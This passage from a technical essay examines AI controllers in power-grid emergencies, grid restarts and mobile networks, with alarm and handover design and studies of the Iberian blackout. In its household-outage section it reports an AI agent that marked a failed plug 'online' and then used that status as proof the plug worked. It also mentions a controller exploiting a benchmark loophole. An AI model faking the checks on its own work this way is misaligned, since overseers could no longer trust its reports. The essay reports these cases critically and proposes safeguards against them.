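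Other emergencies develop more slowly. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an unexpected drop in generation that led to growing overloads a couple of minutes later. Operators may be able to take over in events like this, but only if they hear about the problem early and understand it quickly.

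### The 2021 alarm competition

RTE and its research partners have tested whether a controller can request help early enough. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition with about 100 participants, whose software had to run a simulated grid and warn an imaginary operator when it predicted it would fail.

The grid was about a third of the 118-point test network, and each of the 24 test scenarios lasted a week in five-minute steps. About once a day, at unpredictable times, a simulated attacker disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, such as 15 minutes, also disconnected. The scenario ended in failure as soon as any customer lost power. To prevent this, the software could rearrange substations, switch lines or change the output of generators, and it could simulate an action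 before taking it.

Each alarm had to name one of three regions. Since a real operator cannot respond to constant alarms, Marot and colleagues gave each controller an attention budget, which held at most three units and regained 1.5 units a day. Each alarm used one unit. A controller that had used all three had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues considered anything later too late for an operator to study the problem, and anything earlier too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. The scores they report fit

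$$S = 100\,F\left[1-\left(\frac{t-35}{25}\right)^2\right]$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and $F$ is 1 for the right region and two-thirds for a wrong one. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the square, but it does not reproduce the reported scores.) An alarm 45 minutes ahead in the wrong region therefore earned 56 points. A controller earned 100 points for surviving the week and lost 200 for failing without a valid alarm. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

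The winner survived 16 of the 24 scenarios and gave a valid alarm in 5 of its 8 failures. In the other three, its best alarm came ten minutes before the failure, too late to count. These failures tended to follow an attack on a high-voltage line. The runner-up also survived 16 scenarios and gave a valid alarm in 4 of its 8 failures.

The controllers were worse at naming the right region. Judging by the scores, only one of the winner's five valid alarms did so, and none of the runner-up's four. Random guessing would get about a third right, but nine alarms are too few to show that the controllers were worse than chance.

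Most alarms were also not followed by a failure. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the time it kept the grid running. Some may have been reasonable requests for help with problems the controller then solved, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

The winner conserved its budget by planning ahead. A neural network estimated how actions would affect the lines, and the software searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve the overload. It raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up relied more on fixed rules and reacted to overloads sooner. It had less than one unit of its budget left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

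A further experiment suggests that failures become harder to predict as controllers improve. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. They tested it with a passive controller, which did nothing, and an active one, which searched for remedies. Both controllers eventually failed in all 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for the passive controller and 10 for the active one. Adding a check on what would happen if the attacker took out another line raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The active controller solved the simple problems that the rule could recognise, so its remaining failures were harder to foresee.

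Controllers have improved since 2021. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' 2026 simulation-based controller survived 91% of its scenarios, compared with 67% for the 2021 winner, though on a different benchmark with a loophole that it exploited. Warnings have become more specific too. A 2023 competition in the same series required controllers to identify which line outages they could not survive, and penalised unnecessary alerts. But predictions of failure 25 minutes ahead were still unreliable in the tests by Lehna and colleagues.

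The competition's rules would have counted an alarm for the Granada trip as valid only between 11:33 and 12:23. The first large oscillation came at 12:03, 30 minutes before the trip, which was an almost ideal time for an alarm. But an alarm then would have been too late for the gas plant, and could have helped only if staff had responded with quicker remedies, such as keeping more reactors connected. EPRI also asks why hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use to damp oscillations, did not come online.

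The competition had no human operator, and the attention budget was only a number. The results show how well software could predict its own failures, but not whether a person could have done anything useful in the 35 minutes.

### What monitoring does to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over is hard. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the parts they did not know how to automate. Operators must still watch for rare failures and deal with them, which takes more skill than the routine work did. But they built that skill, and kept track of the plant, by doing the routine work that is now automated.

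People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault, so that the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate and the operator has to take over with the fault already advanced. On a grid, a learned controller might hide a weakening region by rerouting power around it for hours.

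Bainbridge also noted that some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. That is close to the 35 minutes that Marot and colleagues chose for their ideal alarm, which specified only a region.

Later experiments support much of this. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of automation, then took it away. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide. They noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. A tool that only displays an overload is therefore less likely to leave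 operators unprepared than one that also picks the remedy.

Driving studies show that a person can have control before being ready to use it. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A grid operator has far more to understand than a driver who can see the road, so these times are probably a lower limit for any handover that requires a new decision.

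People also stop checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task in 1999. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while students whose aid failed to point out those events responded correctly to only 59%. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice, although reliable instruments contradicted it.

None of these studies tested grid operators taking over from a learned controller, and trained professionals may do better than students. But a real control room has failed in the same way. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working without warning shortly after 14:14. Operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Over the next hour and a half, three major lines failed, and outside callers reported trouble that did not match the operators'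 screens. The operators recognised the software failure at about 15:42. The cascade that cut power to some 50 million people in the US and Canada began less than half an hour later.

New Zealand's operators were much better prepared for the 2024 solar storm than operators taking over from an AI would be, because they had trained on their plan and were already running the grid themselves. Regular practice can preserve some of that readiness when an AI does the daily work, but EPRI notes that Europe has no common requirement for simulator training or certification.

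### What a good handover contains

The warning must come early enough for the operator to notice it, understand the situation, choose a remedy and wait for it to work:

$$t_{\text{warning}} \ge t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

If these take 2, 10, 5 and 12 minutes, the operator needs 29 minutes. An alarm 15 minutes ahead would meet the competition's rules but leave this operator 14 minutes short. The last term varies from seconds for a battery to 90 minutes for the Spanish gas plant. An AI should therefore raise the alarm when a useful remedy is about to become unavailable, even if failure is still far off. On the morning of the blackout, the most useful message might have been a warning at 10:50 that operators had 13 minutes left to order the gas plant to start if it was to be running by 12:33. Nobody knew the deadline then, but software can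 still show which options would run out first if conditions got worse.

The alarm should also give the location and likely cause of the problem. An alarm that reads only "High voltage in the south" could lead an operator to look for a faulty transformer. One that also showed lightly loaded lines, reduced exports and a list of disconnected reactors would help the operator find a remedy. The alarm should also include any evidence against the likely cause, such as a conflicting meter reading.

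Operators need to know what the AI has already changed. By 12:30, staff in Spain had reconnected ten lines since 11:08, cut exports, disconnected reactors and changed the setting of the direct-current link. Because of that last change, the link kept sending 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running short of power. Anyone taking over at 12:30 would have needed to know all this before acting. A learned controller can leave the grid in an even less familiar state. In one scenario of the 2021 competition, the runner-up moved the network far from its normal arrangement through a long series of changes, apparently without a plan, and then failed. A handover should list every difference from the normal arrangement, including changes still under way, and show which ones the operator can safely reverse.

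Before the AI hands over control, it should put the grid in a state that will stay within safe limits while the operator catches up. Suppose the AI wants to hand over a line with a limit of 1,000 MW when the flow is 850 MW and rising by 10 MW a minute. The line will reach its limit in 15 minutes, but the operator from the earlier example needs 29. The AI should first bring the flow down to 710 MW, even if this means running an expensive power station or curtailing some wind. Freezing the controls would not be enough, because the flow would keep rising. If the AI can no longer reach a safe state for handover, it has waited too long, and an automatic fallback should take over instead of a person.

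Handing over part of the work may be easier. An operator could control voltage in one region while the AI kept managing line flows elsewhere. The two jobs affect each other, as the Spanish oscillation measures showed, so the AI would need the operator's approval before making a change that raised voltage in the operator's region.

The handover also needs a default in case nobody responds. The operator should confirm taking control by naming the problem or choosing a first action, because people can dismiss an alarm without reading it. Until the operator confirms, the AI or the fallback controller remains responsible. If no confirmation arrives by the deadline for deciding, the fallback controller acts and the screen shows that it has done so. The AI should also send a regular signal that it is working, and a separate device should raise an alarm if the signal stops, so that operators don't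 mistake failed software for normal conditions.

The default response has to suit the cause of the emergency. When voltage is too high, connecting reactors lowers it without cutting anyone off, so an automatic system can do that first and shed load only if frequency still falls. In Spain, load shedding was automatic, but operators had to connect the reactors manually.

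## Restarting a grid after a blackout

After their grids collapsed, operators in Spain and Portugal had to restart them almost from nothing. The steps in a restart are minutes apart, so people have time to make most of the decisions. Even so, a restart is the hardest case for all three views of what AI should do.

After a blackout, a controller has no running grid to stabilise, as it would in other emergencies, and a fallback controller that froze its settings would leave everyone without power. Each step of the restart also changes the system that the next step acts on. For example, starting a second power station can double the inertia of a small isolated section of the grid, so a rule that worked ten minutes earlier may now be wrong. A learned controller may never have practised a restart, because simulated episodes commonly stop at the point of blackout.

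Operators have few readings they can trust, because meters and data links lose power too. In *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*, Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) found that published data still showed about 10 GW of load in Spain after the collapse, which they could not explain. A model trained on that record would learn that a grid can supply 10 GW during a blackout.

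### From one generator to a whole grid

*Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (Zou, Nikzad and colleagues, 2026) divides a black start into four phases. Operators first split the grid into sections, each with a generator that can start without outside power, usually a hydroelectric plant or a combustion turbine. The sections restart in parallel, so if one collapses, the others can keep running.

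The second phase is to start the other power stations, most of which need outside power. According to CleanTechnica (2025), a combined-cycle gas plant needs 5–10% of its rated output to run pumps and other equipment before it can generate anything, and a nuclear plant needs about 10%. A 400 MW gas plant would therefore need 20–40 MW from the self-starting unit, delivered over lines that must first be re-energized.

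Energising those lines raises voltage, because lightly loaded lines add reactive power, as they did before the Iberian blackout. A typical 200 km line at 400 kV would add about 120 Mvar to an island with little equipment to absorb it. Operators can connect a reactor first or start with a lower-voltage line. An otherwise identical line at 220 kV would add only about 36 Mvar, because the reactive power a line produces is proportional to the square of its voltage.

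Operators connect some customers early to supply essential services such as hospitals and to give generators and lines the load they need to run steadily. In the third phase, when most generators are running, operators connect the remaining customers in blocks and let frequency and voltage settle after each block.

Finally, operators join the separate sections, known as islands. Before closing a breaker between two islands, they have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of the alternating current. If one island runs at 50.0 Hz and the other at 49.9 Hz, the two drift out of step and back again every ten seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong moment would send a large surge of power between them. One power station usually sets the frequency in each island, so operators also have to agree which station will set it for the combined grid.

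### How large a block an island can take

Suppose a hydroelectric plant with a rating $S$ of 200 MW and an $H$ of 4 seconds powers an island at 50 Hz. When operators connect a block of customers, frequency falls until the plant's automatic control has opened the water gates far enough for the added output to match the new load. If the block is $P$ megawatts and the plant adds $r$ megawatts each second, the drop is roughly

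$$\Delta f = \frac{f_0 P^2}{4HSr}$$

With $r$ at 5 MW a second, a 10 MW block lowers frequency by 0.31 Hz, to 49.69 Hz. A 20 MW block makes frequency fall twice as steeply for twice as long, so the drop is four times as large and frequency reaches 48.75 Hz. That is below the 49 Hz at which the defence plan starts to disconnect customers, so relays could immediately cut off customers the operators had just reconnected. For a 40 MW block, the formula gives a drop of 5 Hz, but the plant would disconnect to prevent damage long before frequency fell that far.

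Operators commonly limit each block to 5% of the generating capacity that is running, which is 10 MW here. Zou and colleagues point out that this rule does not account for the island's inertia or how fast its equipment can respond. If the plant could add only 1.5 MW a second, even a 10 MW block would lower the frequency to just below 49 Hz. If it could add 20 MW a second, operators could connect 20 MW at a time and frequency would drop by only 0.31 Hz, so the rule would slow them down for no benefit.

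### Why load comes back larger

Operators also can't be sure how much power a block will draw. Suppose 1,000 homes have water heaters that draw 2 kW each and normally run a quarter of the time. At any moment, about 250 are on, drawing 500 kW in total. After a long outage, all 1,000 tanks are cold, so all the heaters start together and draw 2,000 kW.

*Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of high demand after power returns. Motors and transformers draw a surge of current for the first few seconds. Heating and cooling equipment then keeps the load high for minutes or hours, starting at several times the normal level.

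In the island example, a block that normally draws 10 MW might come back at 20 MW and trigger load shedding even though operators had followed the 5% rule. Operators would need blocks that normally draw just under 6 MW to stay above 49 Hz even if load returned at three times its normal level.

Operators could use a learned model to predict the returning load. Shi and colleagues note that such models can be more accurate than physical ones but may perform poorly in situations absent from their training data. Physical models of heaters and motors need precise equipment details and adapt badly when conditions change quickly. Operators can also measure how far the first few blocks exceed their normal load and use that to plan later ones, leaving extra margin for districts that have been without power longer.

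### How Spain and Portugal restarted

Spain could draw on live grids in France and Morocco. Gouverneur reports that Spain began with their support and added black starts at some power stations later, while Portugal began with black starts at two power stations and got help from Spain later. According to the Spanish government, the foreign links helped energise the first islands in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia, which then powered the equipment that gas plants needed to start. Linnert and colleagues report that Morocco supplied 900 MW and France up to 2 GW.

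The times below come from Linnert and colleagues, the Spanish government, Power Magazine, Balkan Green Energy News, PowerPeak Digest and Red Eléctrica.

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | Restoration begins, 11 minutes after the collapse |
| 13:30 | A 400 kV link between France and Catalonia is back in service |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 17:00 | Red Eléctrica announces that power is back in areas of ten Spanish regions |
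| 18:36 | A 220 kV line from Spain brings power to Portugal |
| 23:00 | Spain meets about 51% of its demand, and 70% of its transmission substations are live |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain meets 99.95% of its demand |

Portugal's transmission grid took just under 12 hours to restore and Spain's about 15 and a half. Spain's gas plants raised their output from about 5 GW before the blackout to about 12 GW, and hydroelectric plants with reservoirs also played a large part. The four nuclear units that had been running shut down safely, with emergency generators powering their cooling, and did not help with the restart.

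In Portugal, the 990 MW Tapada do Outeiro gas plant restarted the grid in the north. The plant sells no power on the market and is kept only as a reserve. The 159 MW Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant and a link to Spain were central to restoring power in the south.

Much of the plan went wrong. Attempts to build islands failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine's summary of the ENTSO-E expert panel's final report. Operators had to re-energise these areas from neighbouring ones. Some self-starting units failed to start, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, and PowerPeak Digest reports that some lines tripped repeatedly.

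Solar power that operators could not control made it hard to keep islands stable. Rooftop panels can resume feeding power into a circuit soon after it goes live. Suppose a hydroelectric plant supplies 60 MW to an island and cannot run steadily below 20 MW. If panels on the newly connected circuits produce 50 MW, the plant has to drop to 10 MW, and it may trip and black out the island. Operators also had too little information about these small generators to predict such problems.

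Voice communication failed at distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' systems kept working. A transmission control room can then have power and a good plan but no way to ask a power station to start.

Smaller problems also took hours to resolve. At 21:39, staff tried to connect a second line between Cartelle in Spain and Lindoso in Portugal, but a faulty breaker delayed it until 02:37. Another cross-border line had been out for maintenance when the blackout began. Staff had to wait for the maintenance crew to hand it back before energising it at 13:39 the next day.

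Forecasts were also unreliable after the power came back. At noon on 29 April, Spain's solar plants delivered only about half the output forecast the day before. A forecast based on weather cannot account for plants that are still disconnected or under orders to limit their output.

The expert panel made voluntary recommendations, including regular, realistic tests of black-start units and clear rules for reconnecting small solar generators. It also called for joint exercises at least every three years, so that transmission operators, distribution companies and power stations can practise connecting load, controlling frequency and joining islands. The panel said grid operators and key power stations should have voice and data links that work for at least 24 hours and do not depend on public telecom networks. That is longer than the Iberian outage, which lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

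### Planning the sequence by computer

Grid operators prepare restoration plans in advance, but they cannot know which generating units will fail to start. If one fails, software could work out a new restoration sequence. There are many possible sequences, since even ten blocks of load can be reconnected in more than 3.6 million orders.

Zou and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. Each line, load, generator and battery has a status $b[k]$, which is 1 if it is on at step $k$ and 0 if it is off. The software looks for the fastest sequence in which

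$$b[k] \ge b[k-1] \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{lowest}}[k] \ge f_{\text{limit}}$$

Under the first condition, whatever comes on stays on. The second keeps the lowest frequency after each step above a safe limit. Further conditions describe physical constraints, such as that a line can go live only if one end is already live, and that a power station has to draw power for a while before it can supply any.

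The method also plans the use of batteries, which operators' current restoration plans leave out or do not explicitly consider. In the island example, a 10 MW battery could switch from charging at 10 MW to discharging at 10 MW just as operators connect a 20 MW block. This 20 MW change would cover the whole block, so the hydroelectric plant could raise its output gradually.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on a modified grid with nine connection points. Frequency stayed within its limits in simulations run in two programs, and using batteries shortened the restoration. Hydro One, Ontario's main transmission company, helped fund the research, which suggests interest but doesn't mean the company uses the method.

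The method assumes that equipment stays connected once it is on, but during the Iberian restart, power islands in Spain collapsed and lines tripped repeatedly. It also gives each load a fixed size, although a block of load may draw several times its usual power when it is reconnected. Its simplified power-flow equations leave out reactive power, so it could propose switching on a line that pushes voltage too high. Operators could enter larger loads, check voltage separately and rerun the software after each failure. With those precautions, it could be useful for drafting restart plans.

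Reinforcement learning does most of its computing during training, so a trained controller can propose a step almost at once. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research that applied the method to local distribution grids. The method found solutions quickly, but the research concentrated on restoring load and did not include the explicit frequency limits that a transmission grid needs. Speed also matters less when operators wait several minutes between steps. Optimisation currently has the stronger case for a transmission black start, because engineers can state the limits directly and see which one rules out a proposed step. Neither method appears to be in use in a control room yet.

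New equipment could also change the restart procedure that the software has to plan. Most solar panels and batteries connect through inverters that follow a voltage set by other equipment. Shi and colleagues review designs that use "grid-forming" inverters, which set voltage and frequency themselves and can start a local grid, or island, without a large power station. Solar power could then help build islands, if operators could control it.

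### AI agents in a household outage

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested nine medium-sized and large language models as AI agents through every stage of an outage, although on the scale of a single home. Each model ran a simulated home through Home Assistant, a widely used home automation program. The researchers treated medical devices as critical, along with high-consumption equipment such as water heaters and car chargers.

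The agents had four hours, one hour or no warning of the outage. Before it, they were supposed to charge the electric car, whose battery would then power the home. During it, they had to keep critical devices running without draining the battery, since the household might need the car to evacuate. When power returned, devices came back in random states, and the agents had to return them to their earlier states. Each model faced 15 versions of every scenario under each of two sets of instructions, which made 810 runs in all. The researchers wrote the first set, and an automatic optimiser revised it to produce the second.

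The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over all three warning times, with the original instructions first and the optimised ones second.

| Model | Critical demand met | Car battery left | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93% → 77% | 15% → 20% | 96% → 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% | 94% → 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% → 85% | 16% → 20% | 81% → 89% |
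| gpt-oss-20b | 92% → 94% | 7% → 7% | 37% → 4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 93% → 89% | 6% → 8% | 20% → 13% |

The best agents repaired nearly everything. But for six of the nine models, including four in the table, the optimised instructions saved battery power to the detriment of critical devices. The weights in a load-shedding controller's reward create the same trade-off, but an engineer can read those weights. The trade-off in these agents came from a long set of written instructions, and its effect became clear only in testing.

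Some individual mistakes are more worrying than the averages. One agent turned off the refrigerator as a non-critical load, although it was labelled critical. Another had instructions not to charge the car while the car was powering the home, but it kept following that rule after the power came back and left the car uncharged. Restarting a whole grid involves many rules that apply only in one phase, such as connecting load in small blocks, so an agent could likewise keep following a rule after its phase has ended.

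GPT-5 mini made a different error when a television plug failed to reconnect. It sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online", then used that status as proof the plug was working. If an agent did this with the faulty breaker at Cartelle, staff would think Portugal had a connection that it didn't have.

The tests used only simulated devices in one home, and the nine models did not include the strongest current ones, so the success rates are weak evidence of what the best AI could do on a grid. Designers can still guard against the mistakes the tests revealed, for example by preventing an agent from editing the readings that others use to check its work.

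### What a learned system could do in a restart

In the minutes between steps, a learned system could rank the options for the next step, have trusted engineering software simulate the best ones, and keep a record of which equipment is live. Mistakes in this work do relatively little harm, because an operator or the simulator can reject a bad suggestion before anyone closes a breaker.

The simulation has to account for unknowns, such as how much load will return. In the island example, the step would pass if the 10 MW block were simulated only at its normal size. Simulating a range of sizes would show that the step is safe only if the load returns at less than about 1.8 times its normal level. The operator could then choose a smaller block or wait for another generator.

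There is no comparable evidence that a learned system can safely carry out a restart by itself. The planning study covered a small simulated grid, and the agent study a simulated home. Neither tested a whole transmission grid with missing readings, units that fail to start and islands that collapse halfway through. Until a system has been tested under those conditions, people should approve each switching step and decide whether equipment that has stopped reporting is safe to energise. The line under maintenance, for example, was electrically the same as any other dead line, but staff had to know that a crew had finished work on it. People should also decide whether a hospital or a power station gets the first available megawatts, because that is partly a choice about whose needs come first.

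### Running without the grid

A system that helps with a restart can't depend on a remote data centre, because the link to it may be down even if the data centre has power. For this reason, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also tested models that can run locally. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the best in their tests, needs about 14 GB of memory, fits on a consumer computer and could run from a home battery.

A control room's backup supply could easily power a computer to run the AI, since one that draws 500 watts uses 12 kWh in 24 hours. The software and data take more preparation. The control room needs its own copies of the model, the simulator, the restoration plan and the grid's latest layout, and none of the software should have to contact an outside server to start or check a licence.

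The system also needs up-to-date information about the grid. Readings should arrive over the operator's own backup-powered links, and staff should be able to enter what a substation engineer tells them by phone or radio. Every reading should show when it was taken, and the system should treat old readings as unknown. Otherwise, it could treat a dead line as live all afternoon because of a voltage recorded at 12:32.

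## Telecom networks and logistics in a crisis

A mistake on a power grid can lead to a blackout within seconds. Mobile networks and supply chains also rely on machine-learning software, but a dropped call doesn't damage the network, and many deliveries can wait a day. The three views on what AI should do in an emergency therefore have different consequences in telecoms and logistics than on the grid.

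### Learned software in a mobile network

A mobile network is divided into cells, each covered by radio equipment on a mast or a building. One site often runs several cells on different frequencies. Low frequencies reach far and pass through walls, while high ones carry more data over shorter distances. *Scalable machine learning-based approaches for energy saving in densely deployed Open RAN* (2026) explains that operators install enough equipment for the busiest hours, so leaving it all on during quiet hours wastes a lot of energy.

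Saving power is one of the main uses of machine learning in telecom networks, where software predicts traffic and puts lightly used cells to sleep. GSMA's *Ericsson - Vodafone UK, AI solutions for improved 5G energy efficiency* describes a system that cuts the energy use of 5G radios by up to 70% in low-traffic hours. GSMA's *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026) reports smaller savings across whole networks, of 5–15% in live deployments of AI power management and related tools.

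Software also steers traffic by changing how much stronger a neighbouring cell's signal must be before a phone moves to it. It also adjusts the radios themselves. Verizon is rolling out a platform nationwide that can reshape the area an antenna covers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*. In May, Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale trials of a neural network on T-Mobile's live traffic. The model predicts radio conditions and schedules transmissions in real time. No person could approve decisions at that speed, so the advisory view can apply only to slower choices, such as which cells to put to sleep.

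### What Level 4 means

TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, rates automation from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), Level 4 software must detect a problem, find the cause, choose a remedy and carry it out, while people still help to set the goal. The software has to do this only in selected scenarios at Level 4, but in all scenarios at Level 5.

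In June 2026, Australia's NBN Co earned a Level 4 rating for handling a single problem, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. By then TM Forum had awarded 40 ratings to 17 operators, but it places most operators between Levels 2 and 3 overall. Some may be lower. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), an executive at the software company Blue Planet said that one extremely large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2.

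NBN's rating covers operation without human intervention in the "standard operational flow". A crisis is almost by definition outside that flow, so the rating is a poor guide to how the software would behave in one. Telecoms Tech News also cites a study of 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

### A surge of calls at 3 a.m.

Suppose a neighbourhood has four cells that can each carry 200 calls at once. At 3 a.m. there are never more than 30 calls, so the controller leaves one cell on and puts three to sleep. An earthquake then wakes people, and 700 of them try to phone at the same time. The active cell carries 200 calls and refuses 500, although the four cells together could have carried all 700.

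The controller may also underestimate demand. If it forecasts from the number of calls carried, it will use a figure of 200, which excludes the refused calls. It might then wake one more cell when it needs three. *Joint Optimisation of Load Balancing and Energy Efficiency for O-RAN Deployments* (2025) makes the related criticism that energy-first control often doesn't account for how the remaining cells will share the load, and so creates bottlenecks.

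In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, Demirel, Wang and colleagues at Ericsson (2025) warn that learned radio controllers may do worse in sudden congestion if they were trained on other traffic. They trained a controller under varied simulated conditions to choose how much data to pack into each transmission. In simulations, its average throughput was about 10% higher than a standard method's, and about 20% higher when users were moving fast. More varied training would help with sudden congestion only if the training conditions included it.

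Demirel and colleagues also advise engineers to exclude unrealistic extremes from training, such as hundreds of phones within a 100-metre cell. That may be sensible for everyday performance, but a crowd leaving a stadium or stuck outside a station in a blackout could put that many phones in one cell.

A simple override would solve most of the problem with the sleeping cells. It would wake them all as soon as a cell is full or the authorities issue a public alert. If each of the three cells draws 1 kW, a false alarm that keeps them awake for an hour uses 3 kWh, which costs well under two dollars in most places. The override can therefore be far more sensitive than one that disconnects customers from a power grid.

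*Agentic Open RAN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a more elaborate design in an emergency surge. A language model turned the operator's goals into numerical limits, and three programs worked within those limits to help users with poor service, balance the load, and put cells to sleep or wake them. During the surge, the 10th-percentile download speed was 0.34 Mbps, compared with 0.28 Mbps on a conventional network. The 90th-percentile speed was 1.08 Mbps, compared with 2.23 Mbps on the conventional network, because the system was designed to take capacity from the best-served users.

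The test used only 20 phones on nine cells, far from the scale of a mass emergency. The fallback is also weak because the programs keep following the last valid policy if no new one arrives, and at the start of an emergency that is the policy for a normal night. When the programs' proposals conflict, a fixed order puts energy ahead of service quality, although separate limits keep a minimum number of cells on.

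### When the mains fails

A power cut calls for the opposite response to the earthquake. The controller should wake every cell to meet the surge if the mains is working, but it may have to switch cells off while demand is rising if the site is running on batteries.

On an ordinary night, the controller's task is roughly to minimise

$$\sum_t \left(c\,E_t + \lambda\,D_t\right)$$

where $E_t$ is the energy the site uses in hour $t$, $c$ is the price of that energy, $D_t$ is the traffic it fails to carry and $\lambda$ is the penalty for failing to carry it. In a power cut, the price hardly matters, and the task becomes

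$$\text{minimise } \sum_t \lambda_t D_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t E_t \le B$$

where $B$ is the energy left in the batteries. The penalty $\lambda_t$ now depends on the traffic, because an emergency call matters far more than a video.

Suppose a site loses mains power and has a 7 kWh battery, a low-frequency 4G cell that draws 1 kW and a 5G cell that draws 2.5 kW. The battery lasts two hours with both cells on and seven with only 4G on. A controller that kept 5G on to meet the surge in demand would give people fast service for two hours and then none. The right choice also depends on when mains power will return, which nobody knows at the start.

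Engineers can program cell sites, without machine learning, to switch off 5G and give priority to voice calls and texts when they run on battery power. A learned controller could ration the battery more finely, but it would need a signal that the mains has failed, and a controller trained only to cut energy bills may not have that input.

### Mobile service during the Iberian blackout

Operators in Spain and Portugal had to ration their batteries during the blackout of 28 April 2025. In *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (2025), Luke Kehoe of the network-measurement company Ookla uses phone signal data to estimate how many people lost all mobile service. In Spain, the share was below 0.5% before the blackout. Two hours after it began, about 12% of users on the worst-affected operator had no service. Losses then slowed until the larger batteries ran out.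 Between 21:00 and 22:00, more than half of users across large parts of the country had no signal. Service came back region by region as power was restored.

Generators could have lasted longer, but they needed fuel. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) reports that petrol stations had stopped working and traffic jams kept tanker trucks from getting through.

When home internet connections failed in Portugal, people switched to their phones, and mobile traffic surged just as operators were trying to save power. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) reports that all the operators switched off 5G and took similar steps to save energy, but the results were very different.

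| Operator in Portugal | Peak share of users without service | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% | Large batteries at many sites |
| NOS | Nearly 30% | More backup power than Vodafone at the sites it runs alone |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% | Uneven backup power, which ran out in stages |
| DIGI | Over 90% | Small site batteries and probably a failure in the core network |

Because the operators all took similar steps to save energy, comparing them mainly shows how much batteries matter and gives little evidence of how much those steps helped. Smarter control can make a battery last longer, but it couldn't have made up for the batteries DIGI lacked.

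Morocco's masts never lost power, but popular websites there took over 20% longer to load because some Moroccan operators relied on internet connections through Spain. A controller monitoring only its own masts would not have detected the slowdown.

### Rogers, 2022

Some of the most instructive telecom failures did not involve AI. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian operator Rogers lost mobile, internet and other services for about 26 hours. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), published by Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a routine upgrade in which staff deleted a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core routers. The routers received more than they could process and crashed within minutes.

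Rogers had first rated the seven-phase upgrade high-risk. After the earlier phases went well, an algorithm lowered the rating to "Low" for the sixth, which allowed staff to skip laboratory tests and senior approval. The algorithm used the success of earlier changes to rate the risk of a different one. An operator might similarly trust a learned controller in a storm because it had performed well all year.

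Rogers then struggled to regain control of its network. Its engineers normally reached the routers over a management network, which depended on the core network that had just failed. Staff also used Rogers phones and internet connections, so many could not contact each other until the company sent out competitors' SIM cards. Without the routers' error logs, the engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

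Operators who plan to take over from an AI in a crisis could end up in the same position as Rogers if the handover alarm, the controls and the staff's phones all use the network the AI runs. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its crisis staff backup connections from other companies. Grid operators also need independent communications in a black start.

Xona Partners also found that a simple limit on how much routing data each core router would accept could have prevented the failure. This supports using simple automatic safeguards, which work even when nobody has recognised the danger.

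### Amazon Web Services, 2025

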